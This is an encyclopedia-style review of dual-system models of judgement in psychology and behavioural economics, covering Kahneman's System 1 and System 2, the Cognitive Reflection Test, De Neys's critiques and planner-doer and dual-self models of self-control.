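# Dual-system models of judgement and choice in behavioural economics, and how far they can be tested

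## What System 1 and System 2 mean, and what it takes to test them

Dual-system models in psychology and behavioural economics explain judgement and choice through two kinds of mental process, a fast, automatic one usually called System 1 and a slow, effortful one usually called System 2. Behavioural economists use the distinction to account for errors of judgement, impulsive purchases and choices that contradict one another. Some describe it in words, while others write it as a mathematical model of two selves inside one person. Critics of these models hold that a single process, working with more or less speed, noise or effort, would produce the same behaviour. Much of the dispute is about whether any evidence could distinguish the two accounts.

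A shopper sees a slice of cake and a fruit salad at the same price and takes the cake. She may have acted on impulse, against a resolution she made that morning. She may have thought it over and decided that she would enjoy the cake more. Or she may have meant to take the fruit and picked up the wrong box while on the phone. An observer cannot tell from the purchase alone which of these happened. A record of many visits would help identify mistakes like the last one. Stanovich and West (2000), in *Individual differences in reasoning*, distinguished lapses of attention, which are transitory and random, from misreadings of a task, which should recur when the same person repeats it. By that reasoning, a shopper who takes the cake on nine visits out of ten is probably not picking up the wrong box. But an impulse can recur as regularly as a considered preference, so repetition does not distinguish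 those two.

### Where the labels came from

The idea that people have two ways of thinking is very old. Evans, in *Dual Process Theories*, finds it in ancient Greek philosophy and in Freud. Several modern psychologists arrived at it separately, including Wason and Evans in work on reasoning (1975) and Schneider and Shiffrin in work on attention (1977).

Research on attention first tied the distinction to firm experimental results. Shiffrin and Schneider (1977), in *Controlled and Automatic Human Information Processing*, had four people memorise four consonants before each trial, then watch twenty displays of two letters, each shown for a fifth of a second, and report any memorised letter they saw. The targets always came from one set of consonants and the distractors from another. Over 1,500 trials the hit rate rose from just over 50% to about 90%, and people reported that they had stopped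 rehearsing the letters. After another 600 trials at a faster pace, the experimenters swapped the two sets. The hit rate dropped below that of complete beginners, and people needed about 2,100 trials to return to 90%, compared with about 900 the first time. In a companion experiment, the same letters served as targets on one trial and distractors on the next. Performance then worsened sharply as people had more letters to remember and scan, whereas the number of letters hardly mattered when their roles were fixed.

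Shiffrin and Schneider called the laborious search controlled and the trained detection automatic. Behaviour could distinguish the two, because controlled search suffers under load and automatic detection is hard to unlearn. That is a better foundation than introspection, though spotting consonants is very different from deciding to buy cake. "Automatic" in this experiment also meant a skill that practice had made effortless, which is narrower than what later theorists wanted. They were interested in cases where a person has an intuition and a conflicting piece of reasoning at the same time.

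*Dual-Processing Accounts of Reasoning, Judgment, and Social Cognition* (Evans, 2008) lists fourteen pairs of rival labels, such as heuristic and systematic, associative and rule-based, and impulsive and reflective. System 1 and System 2 were the plainest pair. Evans also sorted the traits that theorists had attached to each side into four clusters, covering consciousness, evolutionary age, how the processes work and differences between individuals, and found that the traits did not all belong together. Fast, unconscious processes are of several kinds with different evolutionary histories, so "System 1" is almost certainly not one system. Evans allowed that a sceptic might accept only "one conscious working memory system and everything else". Working memory is the small store in which people hold what they are currently thinking about.

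Evans and Stanovich (2013) therefore preferred to speak of types of process rather than systems. In their account, Type 1 processes run autonomously and yield a default response, which stands unless Type 2 reasoning intervenes. Type 2 reasoning is defined by its support for hypothetical thinking and its heavy use of working memory. Speed is not a defining feature, so response times alone may not reliably show which type of process produced a choice.

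### How the distinction reached economics

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman shared the 2002 Nobel prize in economics, and his prize lecture, *Maps of Bounded Rationality* (Kahneman, 2002), did more than any other text to bring the two systems to economists' attention. He described the operations of System 1 as fast, automatic, effortless, associative and hard to control, and those of System 2 as slower, serial, effortful and deliberately controlled. His book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) took the labels to a general readership. Starmer and Sugden (2025) point out in *What Daniel Kahneman thought about economics* that the lecture hardly mentioned economics. Kahneman added the economics when he revised it for the *American Economic Review*.

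In that revision, *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, Kahneman (2003) credited Stanovich and West with the "neutral labels" and treated effort as the most useful sign of which system is at work, because effortful tasks disrupt one another and effortless ones do not. By this rule, multiplying 17 by 258 is System 2 work, and reluctance to eat a piece of chocolate shaped like a cockroach belongs to System 1. He used the statement that System 2 monitors System 1 as shorthand for a hypothesis about what people would do if something disrupted System 2. He called accessibility, the ease with which a thought comes to mind, a continuum rather than a dichotomy, although he put System 1 at one end and effortful thinking at the other.

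The economists Kahneman was addressing used a standard model in which a single decision-maker with stable preferences picks the best option available. Kahneman redescribed this agent as having only one cognitive system, which reasons as well as a flawless System 2 with as little effort as System 1. Behavioural economists had mostly kept that agent and added one flaw at a time, such as excessive weight on immediate rewards. Starmer and Sugden think Kahneman overstated the difference between this method and his own, and they defend adding one flaw at a time as a way to make cumulative progress. Economists also had their own tradition of modelling one person as several selves, and *From selves to systems* (2019) studies how researchers have tried to join those models to the psychologists' two processes.

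### What an observer can infer from choices

Economists rarely ask people why they chose something. Instead, they infer what people prefer from what they choose, a method called revealed preference. If a shopper takes cake when she could have had fruit, they infer that she prefers cake. In 1938, Paul Samuelson proposed going further and defining preference in terms of choice, with no mental state behind it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists have largely not adopted this definition.

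It takes at least two purchases to contradict a stable preference. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, give the condition that a person who picks an option from a large set must also pick it from any smaller set that contains it. Choices fit a single ranking of the options exactly when they always meet this condition.

Suppose that the shopper takes a small slice of cake when the only alternative is fruit. The next day the shop also stocks a slice twice the size at a lower price, and she takes the fruit. No single ranking gives both choices. Two systems could produce this pattern, if the sight of the large slice brought her better judgement into play. So could a deliberate procedure described by Rubinstein and Salant, in which a person rules out any option that another plainly beats, then chooses among the rest by taste. The shopper rules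 out the small slice because the large one is bigger and cheaper, then takes the fruit because she prefers it to that much cake. An inconsistency of this kind is therefore evidence against one stable ranking, but it doesn't show how many processes produced the choices.

Even consistent choices may not show what a person wants. A representation is a formula that describes a person's choices as maximising something, whether or not anything in the mind computes it. A shopper who always picks the leftmost box chooses as if she were maximising a utility that falls from left to right. Rubinstein and Salant give the extreme example of a person who, through some mental fault, always picks what will make him least happy. His choices are perfectly consistent, but an economist could derive a ranking from them that is the exact reverse of what he wants.

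### Identification

Suppose someone writes down a model with two systems. Its parameters are identified, roughly, if we could work them out from knowing the whole population that the data come from (Lewbel 2018, *The Identification Zoo*, a survey of identification in econometrics). If the chance that the shopper takes the cake depends only on her temptation minus her restraint, then a million purchases would reveal the difference but neither quantity separately. A temptation of 5 with a restraint of 3 predicts exactly the same data as a temptation of 4 with a restraint of 2, so the two are observationally equivalent. Dufour and Hsiao (2008), in *identification*, formally define two structures as equivalent when they assign the same probabilities to practically every possible observation.

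The classic example of an identification problem in economics is older than the term. In 1915 Philip Wright noticed that what looked like an upward-sloping demand curve for pig iron was really a supply curve, traced out by shifts in demand. The prices and quantities were accurate, but interpreting them required an assumption about which curve was moving. Lewbel holds that identification always requires a model in this sense, even in a randomised experiment.

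A recent dual-system model shows how much choices can settle and where they stop. Masatlioglu and Vu (2025), in *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking*, regard it as an open question whether such models predict behaviour that existing models do not, and they answer with a deliberately simple one. System 2 controls the choice with probability α and takes the best option. Otherwise System 1 chooses at random, and each option's chance is proportional to a weight w that reflects its pull:

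P(x chosen from S) = (1 − α) × w(x) / (sum of w over S) + α × [1 if x is the best option in S, otherwise 0]

In an invented example, α is 0.4, the cake has a weight of 3, the biscuit and the fruit each have a weight of 1, and deliberation ranks fruit above biscuit above cake. From a shelf with only cake and biscuit, the shopper takes the biscuit 55% of the time and the cake 45%. When fruit is added, System 2 switches to it, and the shares become 52% fruit, 36% cake and 12% biscuit. Cake goes from slightly less popular than the biscuit to three times as popular. A shopper who followed only the weights would choose cake and biscuit in the same ratio from both shelves, so frequencies like these would rule out that simpler model. Masatlioglu and Vu prove that frequencies from sets of two and three options are enough to determine α, the ranking and the relative weights uniquely.

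That is a strong result, but it holds only inside the model, and the formula does not require two systems. Masatlioglu and Vu offer other readings of it, in which α is the chance that a person remembers past experience with the options, or the chance that a person trusts a published ranking. A more general single-process account also fits, because a person with one ranking of the options that varies at random from visit to visit, with suitable odds, would produce exactly the same shares. (The rule for System 1 can already be read this way, as the behaviour of someone who maximises a utility with random noise added.) Their model can fit choice data better than particular rivals with restrictive formulas, but the data cannot identify how many systems the shopper has.

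### Other kinds of data

Rubinstein and Salant argue that economists have no reason to confine themselves to the set of options and the option chosen when they can observe more. The disputes over dual systems draw on five kinds of data:

- Choices from a given set can show whether one stable ranking would account for what a person does.
- Choices of menus, meaning of the set from which the person will choose later, can show that someone expects temptation, as when the shopper walks further to a shop that sells no cake.
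- Response times can add a trace of the process itself, since deliberation ought to take longer, although a close call between two options also makes people slow.
- Behaviour under manipulation, for example while the shopper holds a string of digits in memory, can show what changes when an experimenter makes deliberation harder. Random assignment identifies the average effect of the digits on choice, but that the digits weakened System 2 remains an assumption.
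- Brain data can show whether different choices go with activity in different regions, provided that somebody can say which mental process each region's activity indicates.

### Four positions

Researchers take four positions on what to do with this evidence. Kahneman and the psychologists close to him treat the two systems as the source of bias. In their account, the shopper's first inclination comes from System 1, and she takes the cake when System 2 fails to check it. A group of economic theorists prefers to express the conflict as a formal model of two selves, which can predict how much she would pay to avoid the bakery aisle.

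Other theorists accept only choices as evidence. Hausman (2012), who criticises this view, quotes the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, for whom "utility maximization" and "choice" are synonymous in the standard approach. On this view, economists should judge a two-self model by what it implies for choices, and whether two selves exist is not a question for economics. Defenders of the remaining position deny the division itself. They explain the quick purchase and the slow one by the same process, in which the strength of the shopper's preference and her attention to the decision vary by degrees.

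## The two-system explanation of bias, and whether it can be refuted

Psychologists who trace bias to the two systems want to explain why people keep making the same mistakes. In their account, each mistake requires two failures. Kahneman gave the example of mountains, which look farther away than they are in haze and nearer than they are on a clear day. People cannot help seeing them that way, but they know what the weather is like and could allow for it, and mostly they don't. He counted the mistaken impression as a failure of System 1 and the mistaken judgement as a failure of System 2.

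Critics object that the two-system theory can explain any result, because it can attribute a bias to either system. Whether this objection is fair depends on how much the theory's defenders predict in advance, and they predict more than popular summaries suggest.

### Answering an easier question

Kahneman's account is most specific about where wrong answers come from. Kahneman and Frederick (2002), in *Representativeness Revisited*, proposed a process they called attribute substitution. When people have to judge a property that is hard to assess, such as the probability of an event, they instead report a related property that comes to mind more easily, usually without noticing the swap. For example, someone estimating how many long-distance relationships end within a year may go by how easily she can think of couples who broke up quickly.

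Kahneman and his collaborator Amos Tversky tested this idea in 1973 with a sketch of an invented graduate student, Tom W., a tidy and unsociable man with a weakness for puns. They designed him to resemble students in the less popular fields. One group of participants ranked nine fields by how closely Tom resembled a typical student in each. Another group estimated how many students each field had. A third group, all graduate students in psychology, learned that the sketch was based on dubious personality tests from high school, then ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be studying them. With such poor evidence, they should have relied on the size of the fields. The resemblance rankings were negatively correlated with size (−0.65), so the probability rankings should have been negatively correlated with resemblance too. Instead, the correlation between the probability and resemblance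 rankings was 0.97.

A second invented character, Linda, was described as a philosophy graduate and former student activist. One group ranked eight descriptions of her present life by probability, and 89% of them ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "bank teller". This is a mistake, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Another group ranked the same descriptions by how well each fitted Linda, and 85% put these two in the same order, which makes sense when judging fit.

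Some critics think these people made no mistake, because they took "probable" to mean something like "plausible" and gave a sensible answer to the question as they understood it. Kahneman replied that educated people do not confuse probability with resemblance. He also pointed to the same pattern in tasks where a misunderstood word was unlikely to be the cause. In a study by Christopher Hsee, people who saw a set of 24 intact pieces of dinnerware offered $33 for it on average. Others saw the same 24 pieces plus 16 more, nine of them broken, and offered $23. People who saw both sets were willing to pay more for the larger one. Those who saw only one set probably judged it by its typical piece rather than its total value. Pricing dinnerware is also much closer to the choices economists study than ranking the careers of fictional people.

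### The bat and the ball

The best-known illustration of the theory is an arithmetic problem. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Most people think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents, which makes the bat $1.05. Kahneman reported that 47 of 93 students at Princeton and 164 of 293 at the University of Michigan got this wrong. Since almost any of these students could have solved the problem, he took the result to show how lightly people check the first answer that occurs to them.

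*Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (Frederick, 2005) combined the bat-and-ball problem with two others to make the Cognitive Reflection Test. In one, five machines take five minutes to make five widgets, and the question is how long 100 machines would take to make 100. The answer is five minutes, because each machine makes one widget in that time, but the tempting answer is 100. In the other, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days, and the question is how long it takes to cover half the lake. The answer is 47 days, but people want to say 24.

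Frederick gave the test to 3,428 people in 35 studies, most of them American undergraduates. A third answered no question correctly and 17% answered all three correctly. Average scores ran from 0.57 out of 3 at the University of Toledo to 2.18 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He had several reasons to think that the wrong answer usually comes first. Wrong answers clustered on the tempting numbers. In the margins, people had sometimes crossed out 10 cents and written 5, but never the reverse. Those who answered 10 cents guessed that 92% of people would solve the problem, whereas those who answered 5 cents guessed 62%, presumably because they had noticed the trap. People did much better on a similar problem about a banana and a bagel costing 37 cents, which has no tempting round answer.

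The scores also correlated with economic choices. Given a choice between $3,400 this month and $3,800 next month, 35% of the people who scored 0 and 60% of those who scored 3 chose to wait. Taking the early money implies discounting the future at 280% a year, which is hard to defend on reflection. The gap shrank or vanished over longer horizons. Offered $1,000 now or $100 a year for 25 years, 52% of the low scorers and 49% of the high scorers took the patient option. Frederick suggested that reflection makes people more patient when it reveals a strong reason to wait, but has little effect when the reasons are balanced.

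According to prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of risky choice, people avoid gambles over gains and seek them over losses. The low scorers followed this pattern. Only 19% of them preferred a 75% chance of winning $200 to a sure $100, but 54% preferred a 75% chance of losing $200 to a sure loss of $100. Among high scorers the figures were 38% and 31%, so the pattern disappeared. This well-known pattern may therefore depend heavily on who is choosing.

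These are averages over large groups, and the test predicts individual choices poorly. Its correlation with patience was 0.12, and with taking gambles that paid better on average it was 0.22. It still predicted these choices as well as or better than college entrance exams lasting several hours. It is also unclear what the test measures. Scores correlated at 0.46 with the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam. *Comparing fast thinking and slow thinking* (Lawson, Larrick and Soll, 2020) describes a continuing dispute over whether the test measures a reflective style of thinking or mathematical ability. Attali and Bar-Hillel, who take the second view, found that its three problems measure the same thing as ordinary mathematics questions with no tempting wrong answer. If they are right, a high score doesn't show that someone caught a bad intuition.

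Economists who want to treat the low scorers' choices as errors face a further problem. The ball costs 5 cents whatever anyone thinks, but there is no comparable way to show whether someone should prefer a sure $500 or a 15% chance of $1 million. On a longer version of the test, 82% of those who solved all eight problems took the gamble, against 25% of those who solved none. Stanovich and West argued that when abler people favour one answer, the alternatives cannot be equally good. Robert Sternberg replied that people with high test scores have no monopoly on truth. Frederick proposed testing how widely people share Sternberg's view by telling participants how high and low scorers had chosen and seeing whether they switched.

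### What the account predicts

If the two-system explanation is right, most errors on problems like these should lean toward the substitute instead of scattering, and they do. The people who avoid the error should be those who are able and inclined to check, know the relevant rule, and are prompted to think of it. Knowing the rule should not be enough. Consistent with this, the psychology students who judged Tom W. by resemblance had studied statistics.

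The last condition allows a sharper test. When researchers cut Linda's list down to two options, "bank teller" and "bank teller active in the feminist movement", people without statistical training still made the error at a high rate, but the rate fell sharply among those with training. Richard Nisbett and colleagues similarly found that people reasoned statistically about games of chance, sometimes about sport, and seldom about an individual's personality, even when the problems had the same form.

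If the two-system explanation is right, more time and effort should reduce bias, and hurry or distraction should increase it. Kahneman's list of things that weaken System 2 includes time pressure, a second mental task, being in a good mood and, for a morning person, working in the evening. Most earlier experiments compared hurried people either with people the experimenter had slowed down or with people working at their own pace. A difference between hurried and slowed people could mean that slowing down reduces bias, that hurrying increases it, or both.

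Lawson and colleagues therefore ran all of these conditions together, with 1,706 people and six well-known biases, including the conjunction error about Linda. Hurrying people clearly reduced their accuracy. Slowing them down gave at best a small gain over letting them work at their own pace, and the evidence for any gain was equivocal. The difference in accuracy between the hurried and slowed groups was about the same as that associated with one point on the Cognitive Reflection Test. The researchers also used two easy questions per bias to check whether each participant had a basic grasp of the relevant rule. Knowing the rule improved accuracy beyond the effects of the other factors, by an amount that depended on the person's reflectiveness and similar traits.

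This fits Kahneman's account better than it fits the popular advice to slow down. Someone who doesn't know that a conjunction cannot be more probable than its parts will only apply the wrong method more carefully. But the account does not lead one to expect that more than half of the answers in the experiment would be right even when people had little chance to deliberate. De Neys (2023) reports in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* that the constraints lowered accuracy from 62% to 52%.

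### The charge that it cannot fail

The two-system account can explain any combination of speed and accuracy on the bat-and-ball problem, so no single combination could count against it. On this account, someone who immediately gives the wrong answer, 10 cents, has failed to check an intuition, and someone who gives the correct answer, 5 cents, after a pause has corrected one. Someone who says 5 cents immediately must have a practised skill, like the chess master who, in Kahneman's example, sees a different board from the novice. The account can also explain a wrong answer given after a minute's thought, because Kahneman allowed that the rules people apply in deliberate reasoning are sometimes false, and that people who adjust a first impression usually adjust too little.

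A similar problem affects experiments. Some critics have shown that well-known biases vanish when researchers reword a task, and have concluded that the biases were artefacts. In Kahneman's framework, the new wording brings the right rule to mind. He denied that this was circular, because psychologists know independently what makes a rule easier to recall. His defence holds if a researcher decides beforehand who knows the rule and what will remind them of it, as Lawson and colleagues did with their easy questions, but the critics have a point if the researcher invokes a reminder only after seeing the results.

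The other main complaint is that the features theorists attach to each system, such as speed and lack of effort, do not reliably occur together. Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul argued this in 2009, and added that if they don't, there is little reason to speak of two systems. In 2018, David Melnikoff and John Bargh called the division into two types a convenient and seductive myth. They mainly objected to the assumption, which researchers had made without testing it, that intention, awareness, control and efficiency occur together.

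Behaviour that combines features of both systems is easy to find. A skilled typist intends to type, is aware of typing and could stop at any moment, yet barely needs to attend to the keys. Another example is the recognition heuristic, a rule by which a person asked which of two cities is larger picks the one whose name she knows. *Beyond the Surface* (2024) points out that some theorists have assigned quick rules like this to System 2 because they are sensible, although recognition and familiarity are typical of System 1. If theorists can choose which feature determines the system, they can assign the same act to either one.

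In his critical review *Dual Process Theories in Behavioral Economics and Neuroeconomics*, Grayot argues that these criticisms undermine the descriptive accuracy of economists' dual-system models. He suspects that the models became popular less because of empirical success than because the story of two processes is a convenient way to explain away anomalies. Economists then have to give up either the story or the claim to describe how people really decide. They could reasonably give up the claim and treat the two selves as a device for predicting choices, but then the psychological evidence for two systems would no longer support the model.

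### A narrower theory

In their 2013 reply to critics, Evans and Stanovich agreed that psychologists had produced too many labels, that several of the features were vague, and that the features did not always occur together. They also rejected the idea that intuition causes all the errors and reasoning produces all the right answers, calling it perhaps the most persistent fallacy about such theories. But they denied that any of this refuted their own view. Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer had observed that six paired features allow 64 possible combinations, of which a two-system theory should permit only two. Evans and Stanovich replied that no particular theorist had ever claimed that only two could occur.

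Evans and Stanovich held that a theory needs only one property that reliably separates the two types of thinking. They relied on the autonomy of Type 1 processes and the demands that Type 2 processes make on working memory, and treated speed, consciousness and correctness as mere correlates. They also distinguished types of thinking from styles of thinking. Careful and careless reasoning both count as Type 2, so a smooth range between them is no evidence against two types.

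This version rules some things out. If an answer depends on Type 2 processing, a task that fills working memory must make that answer less common. People under load should give more intuitive answers, not more haphazard ones. Evans and Stanovich pointed to experiments on belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable. Under time pressure or load, people became worse at judging whether the conclusion followed and more influenced by whether they believed it. If the load had only made the task harder, people would have started guessing, and both logic and belief could have influenced their answers less.

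The theory also implies that intelligence should correlate with answers that need Type 2 processing and hardly at all with those that do not. Evans and Stanovich could cite some evidence for this. More intelligent people resisted belief bias better only when the experimenter told them to reason strictly from the premises, as one would expect if they have to decide to use their ability. On the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle about turning over cards, the link with intelligence largely disappeared when realistic content led people to the answer without much reasoning.

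The definition rules out less than it first appears to, because it allows fast correct answers, slow mistakes and conscious intuitions. Evans and Stanovich also gave no figure for how much load, or how little time, would stop Type 2 processing. When people still answer correctly under load, a researcher may conclude either that Type 1 processing produced the answer or that the load was too light. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer would add that a single process that switches to simpler rules under pressure produces the same data. Evans and Stanovich thought that brain-imaging results and people's explanations of their answers were evidence against this view. People can usually explain how they reached a right answer, but as far as Evans and Stanovich knew, no one had ever cited belief bias as the reason for a wrong one.

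### Answering twice

De Neys identified a more specific assumption that experiments can test, which he called exclusivity. Dual-process theorists had assumed that on problems where intuition and logic conflict, intuition cannot produce the logical answer, so anyone who gives it must have deliberated. They applied this to the problems that had made the theory well known, but not to easy questions such as whether 9 is more than 1, which nobody doubts adults can answer without thinking.

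To test exclusivity, he and Bence Bago used a procedure that Valerie Thompson and colleagues introduced in 2011. Participants see a problem and give the first answer that comes to mind, under a tight deadline, while remembering something else, or both. They then see the problem again and give a final answer with no time limit. If exclusivity holds, participants whose final answer is right should usually have given a wrong answer first.

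Most people who ended with the correct answer had not corrected an initial wrong one. *The Psychologist*, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reported that on one set of logic problems participants were right from the start about 30% of the time and corrected a wrong first answer only about 10% of the time. Roughly three in four correct final answers had therefore been correct already. When participants did not end with the correct answer, they were mostly wrong both times. *The Smart System 1* (Bago and De Neys, 2019) applied the procedure to the bat-and-ball problem in seven studies, and again many of those who finally answered 5 cents had given that answer under pressure.

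The results fit the predicted link with intelligence even less well. In *The smart intuitor*, Raoelison, Thompson and De Neys found that cognitive capacity correlated at 0.22 with correcting a wrong first answer and at 0.44 with being right the first time. On the older view, abler people do better because they are better at overruling their intuitions, but in these experiments they mostly had better intuitions to begin with. This contradicts the prediction that ability matters for Type 2 answers and hardly for Type 1, unless the quick answers weren't Type 1 after all.

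A defender can reply that a person who has a few seconds may already be on her second thought when she answers, so the experiment would record that second thought as her intuition. Bago and De Neys found that shorter deadlines and heavier loads typically left the results unchanged, which makes the objection less plausible but doesn't rule it out. De Neys concedes that, because the theory sets no threshold at which deliberation begins, a sceptic can always reply that the constraints were not tough enough, and so exclusivity "cannot be empirically falsified". A theory in which intuition can be logical and one in which people sometimes deliberate before the deadline predict the same answers, so the answers alone cannot identify which theory is right.

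The procedure has other weaknesses. *Beyond the Surface* raises the worry, about a similar experiment on fake news, that participants who know they will get a second chance may question their first reaction earlier than they otherwise would. Feiman (2023), in *Conflict Paradigms Cannot Reveal Competence*, makes a more basic objection. He argues that an experiment that pits one process against another shows how they interfere but supports few conclusions about what either could do alone. Dewey, another respondent to De Neys, defends a different form of exclusivity, which concerns how people select a response. That position is at least coherent, and evidence that an answer came to mind quickly does not by itself show how the person settled on it.

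### Starting to think, and stopping

De Neys's second argument, which does not depend on any deadline, concerns how people switch from intuition to deliberation. Most dual-process theorists assume that people rely on intuition until something prompts them to deliberate. The usual explanation is that System 2 monitors intuitions and intervenes when one conflicts with the deliberate answer. But a person cannot notice that conflict until she has worked out the deliberate answer, which already requires deliberation. Kahneman and others had suggested that a light, nearly effortless check is enough to detect the conflict. But if such a check can reveal the right answer, that answer was never difficult, and if it can't, the check cannot detect the conflict.

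De Neys also finds problems with the alternatives. A third system that compares the outputs of the other two would still have to wait for System 2 to produce one. If people always ran both kinds of thinking side by side, they would waste effort on every easy question and lose the speed that makes intuition useful, since the quick answer would have to wait for the slow one. Some theorists hold that people who make the error never notice that anything is wrong. De Neys accepts that this view is coherent, but it does not explain why other people get the answer right.

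There is also evidence that people who make the error register, to some extent, the information they ignore. In De Neys's example, a person wins a game by drawing a red marble from one of two trays. The small tray holds one red marble among ten, and the large tray holds nine among a hundred. The small tray gives better odds, 10% against 9%, yet many people choose the large one because it has more red marbles. In a control version, the large tray holds eleven red marbles, so it has both more red marbles and better odds. Across many studies of this kind, people who made the error were slower and less confident than on the control version, although a few studies found no such difference.

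De Neys's revised theory starts from that observation. A problem can trigger several intuitions at once, rather than one intuition and one deliberate answer, and one of them may rest on a logical or numerical principle that the person has practised until it became automatic. When one intuition is much stronger than the others, the person feels little uncertainty and answers straight away. When two are close in strength, uncertainty rises, and once it passes a threshold she begins to deliberate. She stops when deliberation has brought the uncertainty back down. The theory thus explains what prompts deliberation, because a person can realise that it might be needed without already knowing the deliberate answer.

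In the marble game, a person with no feeling for ratios picks the large tray without hesitation, and one who handles ratios daily picks the small tray just as fast. Someone in between feels pulled both ways, slows down, and might choose either. This account better explains the two-response results and the doubts of people who choose wrongly. It also makes a new prediction, that people will think longest when rival intuitions are evenly matched, whichever of them is correct. But unless researchers can measure the strength of an intuition before a person answers, they can assign it afterwards to fit whatever she chose, and the theory will face the same charge as Kahneman's.

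Changes in people's intuitions could be one way to test this explanation, and there is some evidence about how such changes happen. In *Do we de-bias ourselves?*, Raoelison and De Neys (2019) repeatedly gave people problems like the bat and ball. Most people's first and final answers stayed wrong throughout. The few who worked out the solution gave the correct answer as their first hunch on later problems. They went from doing the calculation slowly to doing it quickly within one session, which resembles the trained letter detection of Shiffrin and Schneider but took far less practice.

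Training has since become a main line of this research. *Wim De Neys*, a Université du Québec à Montréal page for a May 2026 event, announces a course on recent studies of brief training interventions and acknowledges that the dual-process framework "faces multiple challenges". If brief training can turn a deliberate answer into an intuitive one, a person's answer cannot show which process produced it. For example, a shopper who passes over the cake may be resisting it or may have learned not to want it.

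The older picture remains popular. Güss and Powell (2026) still rank dual processing among the most influential theories in cognitive psychology. Ordinary people also seem to believe that deliberation is the better kind of thinking. In *Even Intuitive Thinkers Prefer Deliberative Thinkers*, Raoelison and De Neys (2026) asked 241 people to rate six descriptions of people who relied on either intuition or deliberation and were right more or less often, and participants rated the deliberative thinkers higher. That preference may help explain why the theory reached the public as a story about a rash system and a wise one, which neither Kahneman nor Evans and Stanovich had proposed.

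De Neys intends his revision to apply whether intuition and deliberation differ in kind or only in degree. De Neys (2021) had already argued that no good evidence settles that question and that psychologists do not need the answer. Others are still trying to answer it, including Forst and Glöckner (2026), who account for both intuitive and deliberate decisions with one single-process model.

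## Economic models with two selves

Psychologists' theories explain which mistakes people tend to make, but they do not predict how much a shopper will spend or what she would pay to avoid temptation. To predict these amounts, economists model the conflict between a patient self and an impulsive self mathematically, so they have to specify what happens when the two disagree. In some models the patient self can always prevail, but exerting control lowers the person's utility. In others one self takes over the whole choice, and the model specifies when. The two kinds of model should predict different behaviour, because a person who can exert control at some loss of utility gives in gradually, whereas a takeover makes her switch abruptly from one pattern to another. *A Review of Economic Dual-Self Modelling* (Embrey, 2019) sorts the literature more finely, by four ways of determining which self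 acts, but finds the same conflict between reasoned and impulsive motives in most of it.

### The planner and the doer

According to standard theory, a consumer cannot gain by restricting her own choices. Shefrin and Thaler (1978), in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, pointed out that people often restrict their choices anyway. For many years Americans put money into Christmas clubs, savings schemes that paid no interest, when an ordinary savings account would have paid some. They also joined pension plans that locked up their money.

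In 1955 Robert Strotz explained why people restrict their own future choices by supposing that their tastes change systematically over time. Shefrin and Thaler thought this incomplete. If a man prefers fish when he shops for dinner in the afternoon but always prefers meat by dinner time, knowing this doesn't tell him which to buy. But a diner who always orders too much when she is hungry and can smell the kitchen regards her earlier, calmer judgement as the right one. A model of self-control therefore needs a way to rank competing desires.

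Shefrin and Thaler treated a person as an organisation with one planner and many doers, one for each period of life. The doer in period t decides how much to consume, c_t, and cares only about the satisfaction it brings, Z_t(c_t), which always rises with consumption. The planner has preferences over the satisfactions of all the doers, V(Z_1, ..., Z_T). Total consumption cannot exceed lifetime income, so a doer left alone would spend what the later doers need. The planner resembles an employer whose staff have their own interests, and Shefrin and Thaler predicted that people would control themselves by the methods organisations use.

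The published version of the planner-doer model, Thaler and Shefrin's *An Economic Theory of Self-Control* (1981), became the starting point for later models. When Thaler won the 2017 Nobel prize in economics, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017) counted this work on self-control among his main contributions. Shefrin (2025) describes it as the first formal economic model with two systems, and compares the planner and doer with Kahneman's two kinds of thinking. The match is loose, because a doer has preferences of its own, whereas Kahneman's System 1 is a set of mental operations. *From selves to systems* argues that models of this family are ambiguous about what their selves and systems are, and that this ambiguity can hinder scientific understanding.

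The 1981 model covered only decisions about saving, and *Unfinished business* (2020) lists temptation and mental accounting among the things the model left out. Mental accounting is the habit of sorting money into separate budgets and treating each differently. Shefrin and Thaler added it in 1988, in a version where people spend nearly all of what they regard as current income and much less of what they regard as savings.

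George Loewenstein and Ted O'Donoghue modelled an affective process and a deliberative one, and used the model to explain, among other things, why people misweigh probabilities. Fudenberg and Levine's *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control* (2006) describes this model as similar to its own but more general, with less attention to tractability. In Isabelle Brocas and Juan Carrillo's model, the long-run self can control the short-run self freely but does not know how unpleasant the short-run self finds work. It therefore offers a choice of bundles in which more effort comes with more consumption. Fudenberg and Levine conjecture that a rising cost of self-control would produce the same pattern without hidden information, because someone who works harder when wages are high would indulge herself elsewhere to reduce the strain. If they are right, finding that people buy more cake in weeks when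 they work overtime would support both models equally.

### Paying for self-control

In Fudenberg and Levine's model, a patient long-run self plays a game with a series of short-run selves. Each short-run self exists for one period and cares about nothing after it. Both kinds of self have the same preferences about the present and differ only over the future. In each period the long-run self moves first and can change what the short-run self wants, though doing so reduces utility. The short-run self then does whatever it now likes best.

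The long-run self can foresee the short-run self's response to every intervention, so it brings about the act it wants with the intervention that loses the least utility. The game therefore reduces to a problem for a single decision-maker, who picks the acts that give the most utility after subtracting the loss from the control they require. Fudenberg and Levine prove this on the assumption that control always reduces utility and that enough of it can bring about any act, along with two technical conditions.

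They then assume that the price depends on how far the utility a person gets now falls short of the most she could have had. Someone with pocket cash x who spends c could have had u(x) and gets u(c). Her utility in that period is

u(c) − g(u(x) − u(c))

where g is the cost of self-control, which is zero when she spends everything and never falls as she gives up more. The long-run self maximises the sum of these amounts over all periods, and multiplies each later period by a further discount factor δ.

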